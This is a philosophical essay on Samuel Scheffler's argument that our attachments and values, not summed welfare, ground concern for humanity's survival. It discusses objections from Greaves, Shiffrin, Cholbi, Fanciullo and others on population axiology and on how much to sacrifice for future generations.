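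Suppose the choir's great-grandchildren give up the carol because they have written music they love more. The old singers might be sad, but they could understand it. It would be worse if a government banned singing, or if an asteroid killed everyone. All three cases end the custom, so a simple wish to preserve it can't explain why we react to them so differently, but Shiffrin's account can.

Cholbi reads Scheffler's reply to Shiffrin as a partial retreat, and Scheffler's 2018 book does accommodate Shiffrin's point. Scheffler says there, as quoted by Westerink, that we want the things we value, "and the very phenomenon of valuing things", to survive and flourish. This addition is sensible because without it, his argument would favour a future in which people sang the same songs for ever over one in which they wrote better ones.

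Scheffler allowed for change in another way in the 2015 lecture, where he said that humans are essentially a creative species who keep developing new ways of living and new kinds of value. Wanting humanity to continue is partly wanting this unpredictable activity to continue. This risks making the conservatism empty, because if *whatever* our descendants come to value counts as carrying on human creativity, then a wish to preserve that creativity doesn't rule out any future with humans in it. Shiffrin's commentary suggests limiting this to changes that happen for good reasons. People who abandoned kindness because cruelty had become fashionable would still be inventing a new way of living, but we would have no reason to welcome it.

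If what matters is that somebody goes on valuing things for good reasons, our successors may not have to be human. Shiffrin accepts much of this. She would find human extinction less troubling if another rational species came after us and "appreciated what we valued and why". In the lectures, Scheffler grants that such a species might be some consolation, depending on what it was like and how its history related to ours. But he doubts that we would find it just as good. He says we care about the survival of human beings even though we know that their values will change, sometimes in ways we would not welcome.

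Reasons of valuation do not explain a preference for human successors over non-human ones, because a non-human choir could keep the carol going just as well. To explain it, Scheffler has to rely on love of humanity, and people who love humanity less than he does may reasonably side with Shiffrin.

A related disagreement concerns what links us to our successors. In the 2018 book, Scheffler describes our concern for humanity's survival as a wish for an unbroken causal chain in which each generation produces the next. Crocker (2021), who quotes the passage, doubts that the causal link is so important, and argues that we should care for Scheffler's reasons even if the link were very unfamiliar. Suppose the last adults died, and machines later raised children from frozen embryos. If these children found the old scores and learned to sing from them, the songs would survive despite the gap in the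 custodial chain. Anyone who valued the songs would surely be glad, though people who want to hand things on in person would mind the gap more and have reason to prefer an unbroken chain.

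## Can this ground concern for humanity without adding up welfare?

A choir that wants its songs to survive has a reason to want humanity to survive. Philosophers usually appeal instead to beneficence, a concern to promote the welfare of people in general, whenever they live. On this view, extinction would be terrible because it would prevent an enormous number of good lives.

The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, a critic of Scheffler's 2018 book, takes 10^16 as a fairly conservative estimate of how many people will live in the future if humanity doesn't die out early. If something raises the chance of imminent extinction by 0.00001%, or one in ten million, the expected loss is 10^16 × 10^-7 = 10^9 lives. A billion people is about a tenth of a world population of ten billion, so Greaves counts this increase in risk as roughly as bad for welfare as losing a tenth of the population throughout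 the next century. Greaves's list of possible causes of extinction includes climate change, engineered diseases and unaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

The calculation assumes that everyone's welfare counts equally, that we can add it up, and that a good life that never begins is a loss. Defending these assumptions requires a population axiology, a theory that ranks outcomes with different people or different numbers of people. The simplest theory adds up everyone's welfare, which makes a vast population with lives barely worth living better than a smaller one that flourishes. Another counts only lives above some higher level of welfare as making the world better. But Fanciullo (2024) points out in *Why prevent human extinction?* that this leads to "sadistic" conclusions, for example that adding a few miserable people can be better than adding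 many people whose lives are mildly good.

### Would anyone do the sums?

Someone who learned that an asteroid would destroy the earth could try to work out whether this would be good or bad overall. It would end all joy, love and creativity, but it would also end genocide, torture and pain. Scheffler says it isn't immediately obvious which outweighs the other, yet he thinks few of us would react by trying to "do the sums". He infers that we care about more than getting the best consequences.

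A consequentialist could reply that we immediately conclude that the losses are greater. Another possible reply is that we think human existence is so valuable in itself that any outcome with people in it is better than any outcome without them. Scheffler mentions both replies in a footnote and finds neither very plausible, but he doesn't argue against them.

He is probably right about how people would react, but this shows less than he suggests. Someone who sees a child fall into a pond doesn't calculate either, and a utilitarian can still hold that the rescue matters because of the child's welfare. Cholbi similarly argues that our first response to extinction need not be our final judgment. The observation does suggest that we are more confident that extinction would be terrible than we are in any particular sum. If an economist calculated that the suffering slightly outweighed the happiness,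 most people would probably doubt the method before they accepted that extinction would be good.

This is why Scheffler thinks our reasons to care about the future don't depend on a finished population axiology. In the last of his 2015 lectures, he pointed out that philosophers don't agree on one, and asked why it should motivate us even if they did. *Attachment and Axiology*, a chapter of the 2018 book, contrasts the two approaches. He argues that our attachments support a fairly specific wish that the chain of generations should continue and that our successors should be able to flourish.

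Scheffler says that beneficence, "properly understood", has a role to play. In a later handbook chapter, he argues that a sense of moral obligation may be too weak or unreliable to get enough people to deal with threats such as climate change and nuclear proliferation, and that our attachments can supplement it. He also accepts that, whatever their attachments, people have some weaker reasons to protect future generations.

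Cholbi argues that people who care only about consequences have at least as much reason as Scheffler to hope that humanity survives. Someone who thinks only experiences have value, and doesn't mind whether their own values outlive them, can still want humanity to last because more time allows for more good experiences.

Cholbi acknowledges that consequentialists' reason to hope humanity survives depends on whether more human life would make the world better overall. If they came to believe that suffering would always outweigh happiness, they would have reason to hope for extinction. People who love humanity would still have some reason to hope that it survives and that things improve, though that reason might not be strong enough. Scheffler can therefore agree that consequentialists share this hope but insist that his reasons for it are different.

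### Does Scheffler justify our concern or only describe it?

Greaves complains that Scheffler mostly describes our concern for future generations. If we ask why we should worry about them, and he answers that we love humanity and value singing, we can then ask why we should love humanity, or why it matters whether anyone sings after we are gone. Greaves thinks these questions are not very different from the original one, though she grants that showing people what they already care about may help motivate them.

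This objection would be serious if valuing were only a feeling, but valuing something includes believing that it is valuable. The singers' special reason to want singing to continue depends on that belief being true, so Scheffler is doing more than describing our psychology. He has to assume without proof that singing is worth valuing, just as Greaves has to assume that welfare is worth promoting.

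It is harder to say why humanity as a whole is worth valuing. Meijers and Wolters are not certain that anyone can explain this without appealing to moral commitments. In a journal symposium on the 2018 book, the philosopher R. Jay Wallace argues that we love humanity as a species that has "historically sustained a complex set of cultural and personal ...", not merely as a biological species. If that is what makes humanity worth loving, we can explain its worth without adding up anyone's welfare.

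Greaves also thinks reasons of interest look self-interested. If future people matter because our own activities would be less valuable without them, we want quadrillions of people to exist partly so we feel better about our lives while cycling to work or hanging out the laundry. Greaves calls it "somewhat grotesque" to give this consideration any significant weight.

Scheffler replies that we have an interest in humanity's survival partly *because* future people already matter to us. Greaves finds this obscure. She argues that if future people already matter to us, reasons of interest add nothing to reasons of love and valuation, and if they matter whether or not we care about them, we are back to the welfare view.

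Greaves seems right that reasons of interest give us no independent ground for caring about future people, but they can still add to our reasons. Parents want their daughter to be happy for her sake, and their own lives also go worse if she is miserable. Their interest in her happiness depends on their love, but it is real, and a friend who cares about the parents has a reason to protect it. Similarly, the value of people's present activities can give others a reason to protect the future.

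Greaves thinks love and valuation also come down to welfare in the end. Future generations matter, and because we are "somewhat decent creatures" who recognise this, they come to matter to us. If so, Scheffler has given a richer description of how people respond to the facts that utilitarians point to. Greaves adds that utilitarians need not treat concern for the future as a duty, or think that sympathy is the only motive for it.

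Greaves is right that Scheffler makes the welfare view sound narrower than it is. But the two views sometimes support different choices. Suppose humanity could die out painlessly and make room for another species, equally numerous and slightly happier. Someone who only adds up welfare should prefer the new species, but people who love humanity have a reason to refuse. Greaves could call this reason a prejudice, but she would then be arguing that Scheffler is wrong, not that he agrees with her.

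### Can Scheffler avoid ranking outcomes?

Meijers and Wolters suspect that Scheffler relies on a population axiology without admitting it. If everyone, whatever they are attached to, has some reason to extend the chain of generations in conditions of human flourishing, then a world in which humans flourish must be better than one in which they don't. This claim already ranks outcomes, and it may also imply that the number of people doesn't matter as long as they flourish.

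Attachment-based reasons don't commit Scheffler to such a ranking. A woman can prefer outcomes in which her brother recovers from an illness without having a theory about which outcomes are best for the world. Meijers and Wolters have a stronger case when it comes to the reasons that everyone shares. Even so, ranking flourishing above extinction is much less ambitious than ranking a small, very happy population against a large, less happy one, and Scheffler can leave most comparisons of the second kind open.

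Questions about welfare are harder to leave open when people have to choose. Cholbi imagines that the human population is falling fast because of environmental damage. We could ensure there are future generations, but their lives would be barely worth living. Cholbi thinks no reasonable person would deny that their poor welfare should play some part in our decision. We might even decide it would be wrong to create such people to keep our own practices going, because we would be treating them merely as means.

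Scheffler can agree that welfare matters, since he wants future generations to flourish as well as survive. But he needs to explain why their flourishing matters. If it matters only because music and friendship are hard to sustain in terrible conditions, then future people's welfare is just a means of preserving what we value.

Love of humanity may not solve this problem. Wallace argues that it does not give us reasons to be directly concerned about the fate of individual future people. Wallace also mentions a worry, found in Nietzsche, that the social conditions that meet most people's basic needs could be bad for great cultural achievements. If so, someone attached mainly to human culture might prefer a culturally brilliant society in which most people were badly off. Attachment to humanity can't explain by itself what is wrong with that preference. Scheffler also needs beneficence, or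 some other moral concern for the people themselves, and his view allows for it.

Fanciullo argues that if welfare and the value of humanity both count, there is no plausible way to weigh them against each other. He starts with a future in which everyone's life is barely worth living, and assumes it is better than extinction. He then makes the lives slightly worse, one at a time, until everyone's life is barely *not* worth living, and assumes this future is worse than extinction. Survival must stop being better than extinction somewhere along the way.

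If only welfare counts, humanity's survival stops being better than extinction when the good and bad lives balance. If humanity has additional value, this should presumably happen later. If it takes only one more bad life, the additional value makes up for almost nothing. But if it takes more than one, Fanciullo thinks the exact point will be arbitrary. It doesn't help to say that some of these futures are neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good, because it is just as hard to say where that range ends.

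Fanciullo directs this argument at the reasons Scheffler thinks we have regardless of our attachments, and sets aside the reasons based on attachment. But people who love humanity also have to decide how bad the future could get before they would rather there were no future people. Scheffler might also reject Fanciullo's starting point, since people whose lives are barely worth living are hardly flourishing.

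Fanciullo's argument seems to expect too much precision. A family deciding how long to continue painful treatment for a dying relative cannot say exactly how much pain would be too much. We don't conclude that they love the relative very little, or that only the pain should count. Fanciullo does show that Scheffler has no exact rate for trading humanity's continuation against bad lives. This is a disadvantage in close cases, but we face the same difficulty whenever we weigh very different kinds of value.

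### How much should we give up for the future?

Meijers and Wolters doubt that Scheffler's reasons for caring about future generations weigh much compared with moral ones. They draw a comparison with global poverty. People in rich countries could probably find reasons in their own values and attachments to prevent it, but those reasons would be trivial compared with how bad and wrong poverty is. They add that we have no obligation to act on the reasons Scheffler describes.

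The comparison with poverty is convincing for some choices about the future. If we leave our descendants a poisoned planet, people will suffer, and their suffering is a much better reason to stop polluting than our attachment to choral music. The comparison is less convincing if humanity dies out because people stop having children, since it is disputed whether never existing is worse for the people who would have lived. Reasons based on attachment matter more here because the moral reasons are less certain. Meijers and Wolters note that puzzles about population do not affect Scheffler's reasons, which can serve as "a second line of defence" against indifference to future generations.

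They also suggest how these reasons might support moral duties. Suppose justice requires us to protect people's ability to live by their own conception of a good life. If Scheffler is right that many valuable activities depend on there being future generations, we may owe it to *people alive now* to ensure that those generations exist and flourish. A government that risked human extinction would then wrong today's cancer researchers, for example, by making their work pointless.

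Grounding concern for humanity in a duty to our contemporaries is promising, but it depends on how much value our lives would really lose if we faced extinction. Rulli (2021), in *On value dependence and meliorative projects*, asks why humanity should be different from an individual who is about to die and can still find much value in the time left. The more value we can find in life while facing extinction, the weaker this duty becomes.

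In *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler makes the much stronger claim that the coming into existence of people we don't know matters more to us than our own survival and that of the people we love. His evidence is that we don't see it as a catastrophe that everyone now alive will die, but would see universal infertility as one.

Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, shows that this doesn't follow. A traveller crosses a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Losing the apples is not a disaster if the oranges are left. Losing the oranges too would be fatal, but that doesn't show that they were worth more, because the traveller could have lost them first. Similarly, when we imagine universal infertility, we already know that everyone alive will die, so we are imagining the loss of both present and future people. Hiller suspects that many people, if forced to choose,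 would prefer their own generation to live on indefinitely, even with no successors.

How much we care about future people is partly an empirical question, and the evidence Hiller cites is mixed. Humanity's greenhouse gas emissions suggest considerable disregard for future people, and economists and psychologists find that people heavily discount benefits to future generations. But psychologists also find that many people, especially later in life, develop a deeper concern for those who will come after them. Scheffler's main argument doesn't require us to care more about future people than about ourselves, so he could drop the claim that we do. But he would then have little to say about how much we should sacrifice for them.

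Suppose a government can either save a million people now or reduce the chance of extinction by one in ten million. On Greaves's figures, reducing the risk saves a billion lives in expectation, so it is a thousand times better. The reasons Scheffler describes don't grow in proportion to the number of future people. A person who loves humanity has a reason to reduce the risk of losing it, but that reason is not ten times as strong if the future would contain ten times as many people.

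Scheffler accepts weaker reasons to continue the chain of generations, but these aren't reasons to create each possible person. A critic therefore can't argue that 10^16 weak reasons, one for each good life, add up to an overwhelming one. He can let the government save the million. This seems reasonable, though many people will feel that the size of the future should count for something. If it should, the explanation has to come from beneficence, because traditions such as singing and medicine need only enough people to keep them going well.

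Riedener argues in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* that we have reason to care less about people in the far future than about our contemporaries, because caring equally about both would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful. This fits well with Scheffler's emphasis on actual attachments. Riedener still thinks it plausible that we should do much more for the far future than we do now.

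### Someone who does not value humanity

Some people feel nothing for humanity as a whole, though many of them still value something that depends on it. Someone without even that kind of attachment would have only the weaker reasons that everyone has, and whatever beneficence requires. Scheffler might think this person is missing something worthwhile, but reasons that come from an attachment apply only to people who have it.

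Greaves's reasons apply to everyone, which is a clear advantage if we want to know what someone who doesn't care about strangers *ought* to do. But they may be no better than Scheffler's at motivating that person, who is unlikely to be persuaded by the thought of 10^16 more strangers.

A pessimist who thinks humanity does more harm than good poses a different problem, because such a person denies that humanity is worth valuing at all. Pointing out how much other people love humanity would not answer the objection. Scheffler would have to argue that humanity is worth preserving despite the torture and cruelty, and it is hard to see how he could do that without some of the weighing that he thinks few of us would do.
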